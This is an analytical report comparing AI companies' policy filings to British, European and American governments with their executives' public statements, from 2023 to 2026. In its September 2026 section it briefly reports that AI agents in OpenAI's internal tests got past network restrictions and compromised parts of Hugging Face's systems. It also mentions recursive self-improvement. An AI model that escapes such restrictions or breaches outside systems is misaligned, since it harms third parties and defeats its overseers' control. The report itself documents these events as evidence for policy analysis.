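OpenAI was more willing to accept legal duties in Britain. It suggested that the British exception could require developers to use lawfully obtained copies, not to redistribute them or use them for other purposes, and to take reasonable measures against outputs that infringe copyright. It also suggested pairing the exception with a ban on unauthorised AI replicas of an artist's voice or likeness, and noted that it supports the NO FAKES Act, a similar American bill. A coder who looked only at strength would rate OpenAI as more favourable to regulation in Britain than in the United States.

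The most likely reason is that the British government had promised to balance the interests of developers and rights holders, so an exception without conditions had little chance. The conditions also followed existing law elsewhere. OpenAI cited EU and Singaporean rules on lawful access, and a Singaporean rule against using the copies for other purposes. The duty to prevent infringing outputs would not have changed much for OpenAI, which said it had tools for this, such as removing duplicate works from training data and teaching models to refuse requests to recite protected text. If a user deliberately got around these measures, OpenAI wanted the user, not the developer, to be liable. Google had made a similar argument to NTIA a year earlier.

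The two filings come closest to contradicting each other on American copyright law. OpenAI told British officials that investing in the United States was possible because its copyright law "has exceptions including fair use that protect AI development", and that a simple regime would give companies in Britain similar certainty. Sixteen days later it asked the White House to watch the copyright lawsuits and intervene where necessary, and warned that the AI race would be over if American developers lost access to data under fair use. The two positions are compatible, since a company can expect to win its lawsuits and still want help with them, but British officials deciding whether to copy the American approach would have benefited from knowing that OpenAI considered it at risk.

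OpenAI told the British government that each country "has the right to craft exceptions and limitations to copyright law" while arguing against applying UK rules to models trained abroad. It also asked the US government to resist foreign copyright rules. These positions are consistent if OpenAI wanted the White House to oppose only foreign rules that apply to training done in the US, but they conflict if it also wanted pressure on other countries to change the rules they apply at home.

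OpenAI also described itself inconsistently in its British response. One answer cited the Stargate Project, its plan to invest $500 billion in American infrastructure, while another counted OpenAI among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that an opt-out would harm. Each description supported the request it accompanied. The largest technology companies do own far more data than OpenAI, but few readers would consider a company with a $500 billion investment plan medium-sized.

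OpenAI's response to the UK consultation doesn't discuss catastrophic harm, but this is almost no evidence of the company's priorities, because the consultation was about copyright. The response's longest passage on preventing misuse answers a question about digital replicas. In it, OpenAI described how it blocked videos based on uploaded images of real children and checked that speakers had consented to the copying of their voices. This passage counts as safety content only if the codebook treats fake images and voices as a severe harm.

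OpenAI left 17 of the 49 questions in its response unanswered, including whether current licensing meets creators' needs and how much OpenAI pays for licences each year. Its silence on these questions is more informative than silence on catastrophic risk, which the government did not ask about.

### OpenAI on severe risk in London and Washington

An earlier pair of OpenAI filings covers safety much better. In written evidence dated 5 December 2023, which the French news site Next later put online, OpenAI (2024) answered four questions from a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Sixteen weeks later it filed its comment on open weights with NTIA. Parliamentary committees ask for written views and publish them, though they are not part of the government and can only recommend policies.

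The Lords asked how credible the risk of a catastrophe was, including one that threatened lives or financial stability. OpenAI did not estimate a likelihood, but wrote that the risks could grow with a model's abilities, particularly if a malicious actor directs the model or if it "is not properly aligned with human values". The point about alignment is close to loss of control, a subject almost absent from the American filings of 2025. A strict coder would still not count it as a mention of loss of control, because OpenAI did not describe a system acting against its operators' wishes.

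OpenAI's evidence to the Lords and its filing to NTIA largely agree on what governments should do. In both, OpenAI wanted public bodies to help develop tests for dangerous abilities, and expected stricter treatment for only some models. It told the Lords that better tests would help determine which systems should face "heightened safety obligations". In the NTIA filing, it drew a similar distinction based on what a model cost to build.

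OpenAI's filings to the Lords and NTIA differ on outside checks. OpenAI told the Lords that it supported policy efforts on red-teaming by independent experts, and that such assessments should inform its decisions before it deployed a model. It did not say that outside checks should be compulsory. Outside red-teaming was not among its main requests to NTIA. The difference may come from the questions, since the Lords asked what regulation should look like and NTIA asked about open weights.

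The pair also helps to date OpenAI's change of mind on licensing, which it supported before NTIA in June 2023 but did not propose there in March 2024. When OpenAI answered the Lords in December 2023 on whether further regulation was needed and what form it should take, it called it "essential to develop regulations that incentivize AI safety" but did not mention licences. Since its next filing in Washington didn't propose licensing either, the UK venue probably doesn't explain the omission, and OpenAI's support had probably faded by December 2023.

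In 2023 OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", but also that copyright law did not forbid training. Fourteen months later it asked for a new exception in British copyright law, which would be unnecessary if that law clearly allowed commercial training. OpenAI could answer that it trained its models elsewhere and wanted certainty before doing so in Britain. Even so, its 2023 claim about what copyright law allowed was too general for a committee concerned with Britain.

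In 2023 OpenAI told the Lords that it offered website owners an "easy" way to block its web crawler. In 2025 it argued that an opt-out law would be unworkable, partly because robots.txt, the file that website owners use for this, cannot distinguish between works on the same site. These remarks are less contradictory than they look, because blocking a whole website can be easy while reserving the rights in a single photograph is hard. But OpenAI stressed how easy opting out was when it wanted credit for a voluntary practice, and how hard it was when it opposed a legal requirement.

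### European rules in British and American filings

The European Commission published no individual responses to its 2024 consultation on general-purpose AI, but OpenAI's British response contains a little of what is missing. Asked for its views on the EU's approach to transparency, OpenAI described what it had recommended to the Commission's AI Office about disclosing training data:

- Developers should be able to give approximate amounts of data instead of exact figures.
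- The AI Office should be cautious about requiring details, such as the regions represented in the data, that would take complex and expensive analysis to find.
- Developers should explain in prose how they acquired their data, without giving amounts for each type of data and each method of acquisition.

OpenAI did not say whether it made these points in the consultation, in comments on drafts or in meetings. The points closely match its request to the British government for disclosure "at a high level", with no lists of individual works or web addresses.

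Google asked the White House to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements" like those the EU was considering, according to passages quoted by Transformer. It also wanted American officials to deter foreign governments from restricting AI development by American companies. Google's US filing therefore includes some of its views on European rules, though it may well have expressed them more politely to the EU.

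In its response to the UK consultation, OpenAI cited the EU's copyright opt-out system as a warning, because it had left developers and rights holders unsure which methods of opting out were valid. On transparency, OpenAI argued that Britain should require no more than EU law does, because going further would put the UK at a disadvantage. It also advised Britain against setting its own standards for labelling AI-generated content, since developers with a European presence would probably follow the EU's anyway.

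These positions are consistent if OpenAI's main aim was to face as few sets of rules as possible. It had told the Lords that countries' rules should be "as coordinated as possible", and it asked Washington to exempt companies from state rules on frontier model security. Google's proposal that other countries accept tests done by a developer's home government would serve the same aim. Companies that serve many countries save money under a single set of rules, whatever its content. But the common rules they proposed were usually the less demanding ones, so it is hard to separate their wish for uniform rules from a wish for less regulation.

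Accounts of lobbying on the EU's AI Act add a little detail, but they are weaker evidence than filings because they are second-hand and don't give the company's full wording. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Google DeepMind opposed classifying general-purpose models as "high-risk" and argued that rules should target the products people build with them. In its 2025 American filing, Google likewise said regulation should focus on "specific applications". Meta lobbied for exemptions for open-source systems in Europe, consistent with its American filings.

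The Future of Life Institute reports that in 2023 OpenAI lobbied European officials to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. That same year, OpenAI told NTIA that it supported licensing for future models. The EU was finishing its AI Act at the time, while Congress was not close to passing a licensing law. This suggests that a company's support for regulation depends on how soon the rules would bind it.

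Trade bodies also treat voluntary and compulsory measures differently. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum asked the US government to support voluntary testing. Transformer reported that in the same week CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, complained that the EU's draft code of practice still contained "burdensome external risk assessments". The Future of Life Institute lists CCIA's wider organisation among the groups through which Meta opposed a New York AI safety bill. Both bodies' positions suit a company that accepts outside testing only if it is voluntary.

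### Google's disputed position on British copyright

Google also answered the British copyright consultation, but press reports disagree about what it wanted. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI and Google Reject UK Government's AI Copyright Proposal* on the news site TechRepublic, reports that both companies rejected the opt-out and suggested that a broad exception would be better for everyone. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, analysed the responses then available and found that Google had sought an amended version of the opt-out, while OpenAI wanted much wider freedom.

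Both could be partly right if Google preferred a broad exception but proposed changes to the opt-out in case the government insisted on one. Finding out would require reading the filing.

On either account, Google wanted British law to permit more training on copyrighted work, which matches its defence of fair use and data-mining exceptions in Washington. If Press Gazette is right, OpenAI took a harder line than Google in London, as it did in Washington, where OpenAI predicted defeat by China without fair use and Google did not. If so, the difference probably comes from the companies rather than from either consultation.

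### How the form of a consultation affects the answers

The OpenAI and Google filings are mostly prose, so the companies could choose what to stress. The EU's 2020 consultation on AI regulation also had a questionnaire with fixed answers, which let researchers compare respondents numerically. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith 2023), published in *Business and Politics* in February 2024, used these answers to test whether businesses wanted laxer rules than other organisations.

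The Commission received 1,216 contributions. Tallberg and colleagues excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU, which left 505. Businesses and their associations supplied 201 of these, including 52 from the technology sector. The rest came from academic institutions, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), trade unions, public authorities and others.

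The study gave each respondent two scores from 1 to 5. The first averages six answers about the importance of concerns such as danger to safety and discrimination. The second averages six answers about the importance of mandatory requirements such as human oversight, record-keeping and accuracy. The table gives the average scores predicted by the study's statistical model.

| Respondent | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
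|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried about AI and less keen on strict rules than every other group, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology businesses rated them about as highly as other businesses did (4.06 against 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Technology businesses seemed about 0.4 points less concerned about AI than other businesses, but the evidence for that gap was weak.

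The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Tallberg and colleagues measured the strength of these sectors with an index of 17 indicators, such as funding for AI start-ups. From the bottom to the top of the index, the predicted business score fell from 4.4 to 4.1 for mandatory requirements and from 4.1 to 3.8 for concern. The United States has the strongest AI industry, so the pattern suggests that American developers would prefer relatively lax rules. This is an extrapolation, because almost all the data come from organisations with a base in Europe.

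The study can't show what frontier developers want. It names none of them in its results, and the consultation closed more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also compares what different organisations told one government, so it doesn't show whether the same organisation tells different governments different things.

Responses to the EU consultation suggest that the question format affects how companies appear to view regulation. In the questionnaire, businesses rated the importance of mandatory requirements at more than 4 out of 5 on average. Yet in written comments to the same consultation, the industry body CCIA Europe warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation", and another, Digital Europe, wanted to "avoid burdensome requirements". A respondent can rate human oversight as very important and still oppose most ways of enforcing it. If the US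 government had used the same questionnaire for its AI Action Plan, the American filings might have looked much friendlier to regulation. Comparing a company's questionnaire answers to one government with its open letter to another would therefore partly measure the difference in format.

Publicity and timing affect who responds to a consultation. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares NTIA's open-weights inquiry with consultations in Australia and Colombia, looking at how each government sought responses, who replied and whether officials used the replies.

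| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical AI | Open model weights |
| Time to respond | About nine weeks | Nine days | About a month |
| Publicity | Discussion paper, 11 roundtables, online town hall | Website and social media posts | Official notice and speeches |
| Responses | 510, of which 447 published | 73 | 326 |
| Individuals | 36% | 1% | 74% |
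| Firms or private sector | 24% (106) | 25% (18) | 9% (30) |
| Academic and research bodies | 15% | 58% | 8% |

Australia has the smallest population of the three and received the most responses, which Aaronson and Moreno link to its greater efforts to reach people. They also note that an official report on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, came out during the consultation, which may have made Australians more willing to comment on AI. The study can't separate these causes because it covers three countries that each consulted on a different subject.

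The share of responses that came from firms also depends on how many other people responded. Firms submitted 24% of the published Australian responses and 9% of the American ones, partly because individuals made up so much of the American total. But Australia also received more than three times as many filings from firms, so the number of individual responses doesn't explain the whole difference.

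In Colombia, the ministry released its draft only two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement. Its online form asked for personal details, such as ethnicity and disability, and Aaronson and Moreno found it difficult to link comments to organisations. The lack of an identifiable submission from a frontier developer is therefore weak evidence that it had no interest in Colombian policy. The company may not have heard of the consultation in time, or an employee may have replied without the company's name appearing.

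Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments changed its policies because of the comments. Australia came closest, with a report that explained how suggestions from named respondents, including the American software company Salesforce, related to its plans for a temporary expert group. A company has more reason to make specific requests if it expects a reply like this than if it expects only an acknowledgement.

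### Missing filings

Aaronson and Moreno chose their countries partly because the governments had published the comments they received. The EU's 2024 consultation and two British ones, one on AI regulation and one on copyright, would not have met that condition, so outsiders can usually compare only the filings that companies publish themselves.

Comparing only published filings probably makes companies look more consistent than they are. OpenAI published its British response knowing that American officials, rights holders and journalists could read it. A company whose two filings clearly contradicted each other would have good reason to keep one private.

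The comparison also depends heavily on OpenAI, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may vary their messages more or less than it does. Anthropic would be the most interesting to add, because it made the strongest safety requests in Washington. If its British or European filings of 2025 asked for compulsory testing without the conditions in its American one, that would be good evidence that it had softened the American filing for its audience.

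In Britain, Parliament is a better source than the ministries. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee lists the written evidence to its language model inquiry by respondent, alongside hearings, including one with Google DeepMind in November 2023. In April 2025 a House of Commons committee published a letter from OpenAI (2025) about its copyright response, 27 days after the letter's date. The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Google's global head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, for its inquiry into AI regulation. Oral evidence is harder to compare with a filing, though, because committee members choose the follow-up questions and witnesses have no time to polish their wording.

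For Europe, the call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's 2025 plan to simplify its digital rules, is easier to compare with the American request for rules that hinder AI than the consultations on general-purpose AI are. The call and the American request came in the same autumn, and both asked which rules to relax, so very different questions could not explain a difference between a company's two answers. The Commission normally posts feedback on such calls on its "Have Your Say" portal.

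## Company filings compared with what their executives say in public

Critics often charge that AI companies' leaders warn the public about catastrophe and then ask governments for cheap electricity and lighter rules. Testing that charge requires comparing filings with interviews, essays, speeches and testimony, which also reach voters, customers, investors and staff. Comparing filings sent to different governments can't test it, because companies write all of them for officials.

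### Pairing a statement with a filing

A fair comparison pairs an executive's public statement with a filing from their company on the same topic, and gives both dates. As when comparing two filings, the closer the dates, the less likely the company changed its position in between.

A pair can show three kinds of gap:

- Omission: an executive stresses a risk in public, and the company's filing leaves it out.
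- Weakening: an executive calls for a binding rule, and the filing asks for a voluntary or conditional one.
- Contradiction: the statement and the filing are incompatible, by the same test as for two filings.

Proving that a filing omits something an executive said in public requires the filing's full text. A filing can be called weaker than an executive's public statement only if the executive asked for a rule, and executives often give warnings without asking for one. A filing contradicts an executive's statement only if the company held both positions at about the same time.

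### Altman and OpenAI

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee his worst fear was that the people developing AI would "cause significant harm to the world" (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). He proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could take a licence away from a developer that broke safety standards.

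OpenAI filed its comment with NTIA within a month of Altman's statement and supported licensing a little more tentatively than he had. A strict coder might record a slight weakening, but Altman and his company told two parts of the government essentially the same thing.

On 30 May, between the testimony and the filing deadline, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence extinction-risk statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. The statement called for no particular policy, so comparing a company's filing with it can show that the filing left out extinction risk, but not that the filing weakened a policy the company's executive had supported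 in public.

Compared with the two statements of May 2023, OpenAI's filing of March 2025 omitted some points and weakened others. It presented artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human work, as close at hand, and said that people's access to it needed protection from both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" (OpenAI). In 2023 Altman had worried about harm that the AI industry might cause, but in the filing the main threats came from governments. OpenAI asked for help against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but did not discuss extinction or loss of control. It also proposed a voluntary partnership, where Altman had proposed a licence.

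Altman's 2023 Senate testimony and OpenAI's March 2025 filing are 22 months apart, and his public position had also changed by the time OpenAI filed. His February 2025 post "Three Observations" made two points about the cost and scaling of AI that OpenAI repeated almost word for word in the filing a month later. On 8 May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release models would be disastrous for America's lead. On the day OpenAI filed, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that the leading companies' message had shifted from "begging for regulation" to confidence about growth and beating China. The gap between the testimony and the filing therefore reflects a change in OpenAI's position between 2023 and 2025 much more than a difference between what it said in public and what it filed.

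OpenAI's 2025 statements also show a smaller gap. In "Three Observations", Altman told readers to expect some unpopular decisions and limits for the sake of safety, but OpenAI proposed no such limits to the White House that year. This counts as an omission, though Altman did not say whether he meant limits set by governments or by OpenAI itself.

Altman's public support for regulation also depended on where he was speaking. Eight days after his Senate testimony, he said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within days. The same year, OpenAI pressed EU officials to delay transparency requirements and limit liability for general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute. These positions come closer to contradicting his support for regulation than anything in OpenAI's American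 filings. OpenAI could answer that Altman wanted licences for future models, while the EU was about to regulate models OpenAI already sold.

### Amodei and Anthropic

Anthropic's 2023 filing was consistent with its chief executive's testimony that year. In June the company asked NTIA for mandatory outside red-teaming and for research on evaluating deception and autonomy. In July Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee that the most powerful new models should be tested and audited.

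In the closest pair from 2025, Anthropic's filing was clearly weaker than Amodei's public statement. On 11 February, after the Paris AI summit, Amodei called the event a missed opportunity and argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of companies' safety policies and help measure several dangers, including the risk from AI systems acting autonomously. Anthropic's filing of 6 March asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to disclose more. It did ask for government testing of national security risks, but its nearest reference to autonomy was a proposed study of "control over" highly agentic models.

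The February statement and the March request appeared 23 days apart, both under President Trump, so neither a slow change of mind nor a change of president explains the difference. By July Anthropic was asking for transparency standards again. The February statement is therefore further evidence that Anthropic softened the March request for the officials reading it. Anthropic is not known to have explained the difference.

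An executive's public statements can be more dramatic than the company's filing and still reflect the same concerns. Four days after Anthropic's filing, Amodei discussed American leadership in AI and the outlook for frontier models at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute (Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025)). He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of computer code within three to six months. Anthropic made no forecast as striking in its filing, but it did ask the government to track how Americans use AI and to study how AI might affect the tax base. Concern about jobs and the economy appeared in both the talk and the filing.

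Anthropic's March filing made no request about state AI laws, but it predated a proposal by Republicans in Congress to block those laws for ten years. Amodei responded to that proposal in June, arguing in the *New York Times* that states should keep their power to set transparency and safety standards.

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning of "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage without quick and sensible intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The essay is hard to compare fairly with the much calmer filing of March 2025, because the two are ten months apart and models improved a great deal in that time.

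### Hassabis and Google, Zuckerberg and Meta

Hassabis signed the extinction-risk statement about two weeks before the NTIA deadline in 2023. Google told NTIA that it preferred to rely on each industry's existing regulators, with advice from NIST. The two positions don't contradict each other, but Google's proposal suits risks that arise within one industry, such as a faulty medical device, much better than a danger that no single industry's regulator is responsible for.

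In April 2025 Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the race for AI dominance could become a race to the bottom on safety, and that leading companies and countries needed to coordinate more. In its Action Plan response, filed 38 days earlier, Google asked for international agreement on risk thresholds, which fits his call for coordination. But Google said nothing about competition leading companies to cut corners. It treated competition as a reason for lighter rules and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risk, a marked difference in tone from Hassabis's remarks.

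Meta's filing and Zuckerberg's public remarks were consistent in 2024. Meta told NTIA in March that some of its models should stay closed, at least at first. Three weeks later Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not publish a model's weights if its abilities changed so much that doing so seemed irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. Press accounts of Meta's March 2025 filing mention no such caution. This contrast is tentative because it relies on press accounts and because Zuckerberg wrote more than four months after the filing.

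| Company | Public statement | Filing | Time apart | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, May 2023: license the most capable models | NTIA, June 2023: supports developing a licensing system | Under a month | None, or slight weakening |
| OpenAI | Altman's testimony and the extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | OSTP, March 2025: voluntary partnership | 22 months | Omission and weakening |
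| OpenAI | Altman, February 2025: expect unpopular limits for safety | OSTP, March 2025: proposes none | About a month | Omission |
| Anthropic | Amodei, July 2023: testing and auditing | NTIA, June 2023: compulsory outside red-teaming | Under two months | None |
| Anthropic | Amodei, February 2025: enforce transparency | OSTP, March 2025: "encourage" disclosure | 23 days | Weakening |
| Google | Hassabis, April 2025: racing could harm safety | OSTP, March 2025: too much attention to risk | 38 days | Omission |
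| Meta | Zuckerberg, April 2024: may keep some models closed | NTIA, March 2024: some models should stay closed at first | Three weeks | None |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, July 2025: superintelligence raises safety concerns | OSTP, March 2025: opposes limits on open models | Over four months | Omission, judging by press accounts |

Chief executives speak in public hundreds of times a year, so a critic can usually find a remark that clashes with a filing, and a defender can find one that matches. These eight pairs show that gaps exist, but not how common they are. Measuring how common they are would require collecting everything an executive said in public during a fixed period around each filing, such as 60 days on either side, before classifying any of it.

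### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Executives do more than warn when they speak in public. Leach studied all six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by the subcommittee that heard Altman, which produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She used thematic analysis, grouping passages, most of them about three lines long, by the ideas they shared.

Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

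- AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman spoke of tools that might one day help to address climate change and cure cancer, and added that current systems couldn't. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.
- AI is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.
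- AI should serve American values and leadership. Dally wanted safeguards balanced against "preserving the U.S. lead".

All these ideas resemble the 2025 Action Plan filings more than the extinction-risk statement. The argument about American leadership was therefore in use before the change of government and before DeepSeek released R1. However, most of the industry witnesses Leach quotes on that idea came from companies such as Nvidia and IBM, not from frontier developers.

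She also quotes Altman telling senators that a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers working at a smaller scale, a position he has kept to. OpenAI made a similar point in 2024, when it told NTIA that developers of cheaper models should not be expected to provide catastrophic-risk assessments, and again in 2026.

Leach coded the passages herself, so it is unclear whether a second coder would have found the same themes. She was also looking for ideas that benefit the industry, and her themes cover how witnesses described AI, not which rules they wanted. She concludes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Altman had proposed a licensing agency, and in September 2023 Blumenthal published a licensing framework with Senator Josh Hawley.

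Her claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is also too strong. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but 21 people testified. The ten appear to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two academics with industry ties who are prominent critics of the companies.

### September 2026

The public statements became much stronger in 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

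On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He had also signed the introduction to the 2025 filing, so the two documents can be compared as statements by the same person.

| Subject | Filing, 13 March 2025 | Post, 9 September 2026 |
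|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for frontier models | "Purely voluntary" partnership | Mandatory, based on what models can do |
| State laws on frontier models | Exempt participating companies | Support them until Congress acts |
| Independent assessment | None requested | Required, preferably by federal law |
| Incident reporting | None requested | Notice to organisations whose systems a model breaches; federal reports of other serious incidents |
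| Pace of development | No limits | Shared standards for when to slow or stop |
| China | The main argument | Not mentioned |

OpenAI reversed its position on most of these subjects. In 2025 it argued that state laws would give Chinese developers an advantage. In 2026 Lehane wrote that strong safeguards "are not a concession against innovation". NDTV's syndicated report *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. The change was also a partial return to OpenAI's position in 2023, when it supported licensing.

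OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which it had not supported before. Lehane said it did so after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". According to NDTV, OpenAI had lobbied against some of them. Lehane's explanation is plausible for the four bills but doesn't account for the whole shift. A policy agenda that OpenAI had put online by June 2026, before the incident at Hugging Face came to light, already supported frontier safety laws in California and New York and a similar bill in Illinois.

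OpenAI's endorsements tended to come late. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that all four California bills had passed the legislature when OpenAI announced its support, and that the governor signed two of them the same day. A company gives up little by backing a bill at that stage. OpenAI's support for independent audits in a Massachusetts bill still under consideration and its request that Congress act before adjourning in December are better evidence of commitment.

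Amodei's essay appeared the same week. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He had two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

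1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

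Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman's reply went a little further than OpenAI's written position of three days earlier, in which Lehane asked Congress for testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and better cybersecurity, but not for evaluators based inside companies or a legal limit on the speed of progress.

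None of these documents is a filing, and the companies' latest comparable filings were still from 2025. A strict comparison would therefore pair the September 2026 documents with OpenAI's October 2025 request for electricity or Anthropic's March 2025 filing, and any differences would mostly reflect the time that had passed.

Amodei's later writing is more useful for comparing his views with Anthropic's requests, because it is about legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "long advocated" requirements for risk assessment. This is true of its 2023 filing and its October 2024 post on targeted regulation, but less so of its 2025 filing, in which Anthropic wanted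 compulsory testing only if evidence showed critical risks.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay online by June 2026, had also weakened the case for the order of steps in that filing by arguing that AI was moving too fast for political institutions to keep up. Anthropic had asked the government to build its capacity to gather evidence before deciding on compulsory tests, which is a slow route if the essay is right.

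The companies' strong public statements in 2026 may also have served their interests. Dave Karpf agreed that competition makes AI's risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public (Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could preserve their lead. But Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, which gives it a strong reason to keep growing quickly. Amodei's call for restraint would be hard to reconcile with those commitments if governments enforced it. By November, though, Anthropic had begun the part it could do alone, working with embedded evaluators.

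### The Future of Life Institute's criticism

The Future of Life Institute has done the most to record what companies lobby for. Its index of AI companies' safety practices includes an indicator on policy engagement, which lists each company's position on the EU's AI Act, state safety bills and federal preemption. The institute itself campaigns for stricter AI regulation and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

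The indicator covers companies' lobbying but does not compare it with what their executives say about risk. It also mixes kinds of evidence that a study of filings would keep separate. In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute included an X post by Musk supporting California's SB 1047 as evidence for xAI, letters from trade groups as evidence for Google and Meta, and Google's Action Plan filing as a position of Google DeepMind. Treating Google's filing as Google DeepMind's position affects any comparison with Hassabis's public statements, because he runs Google DeepMind and the filing may not reflect his priorities.

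Some of its judgements are debatable. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute described Anthropic as "deviating from its previous stance" for preferring federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. But according to the same entry, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which the company considered necessary given how fast models were developing. A company can prefer federal rules and still oppose blocking state laws before those rules exist.

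In a 2025 talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, accused the companies of inconsistency. He said that in Washington they distract officials with minor subjects, exaggerate the threat from China, and undermine state laws. He asked them to bring their lobbying closer to what they say about "massive risks" in podcasts.

Brakel's example of distraction was OpenAI's campaign for a tax credit to train people who install ventilation in data centres. OpenAI devoted much of its Action Plan filing to infrastructure, but the administration had asked how to sustain American dominance, so a request about data centres was relevant. OpenAI wrote little about severe risk in a filing where it could choose its own subjects, which better supports Brakel's argument.

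His claim about China is better supported. OpenAI and Meta both used the threat from China to argue against rules they disliked. For Anthropic, he cited only an "undertone" in one of Amodei's essays.

Brakel's third accusation doesn't fit every company he named. He said the companies "all talk about a fragmented regulatory environment" and mentioned Anthropic's lobbyists alongside those of DeepMind and Microsoft. But Anthropic made no request about state laws in its filing, and according to his own institute's index, the company lobbied against federal preemption in 2025.

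Brakel compared the situation to past failures over tobacco and climate change, but the comparison only partly fits. Tobacco companies denied dangers that their own research had found, whereas AI executives have described the dangers of their products in public. Brakel objects that their lobbying doesn't match their warnings.

### Testing the charge of inconsistency

Companies and their defenders have four main replies to the charge.

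One defence of the differences between companies' filings and their executives' public statements is that a filing answers the questions the government asked. This reasonably explains OpenAI's silence on catastrophe in the British copyright consultation, and the content of filings about electricity or regulatory barriers. It is a poor defence of the 2025 Action Plan filings, because companies chose their own subjects, and it does not work at all for disclosure, which Anthropic raised itself.

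Executives also sometimes speak for themselves rather than for their companies. The signatories of the extinction-risk statement signed as individuals, and Hassabis heads only one part of Google. But Altman testified as OpenAI's chief executive. Amodei publishes essays on his personal website, but he used one of them to commit Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, so readers can reasonably treat that essay as company policy.

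Views change, sometimes for good reasons. Amodei wrote that pausing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He stated this argument openly and named the developments that changed his mind. A real change of view should appear in speech and filings at about the same time. OpenAI met that standard in 2025, when Altman opposed government approval of models within two months of the filing. Anthropic did not, because it took a firm position in February, a soft one in March and a firm one again in July.

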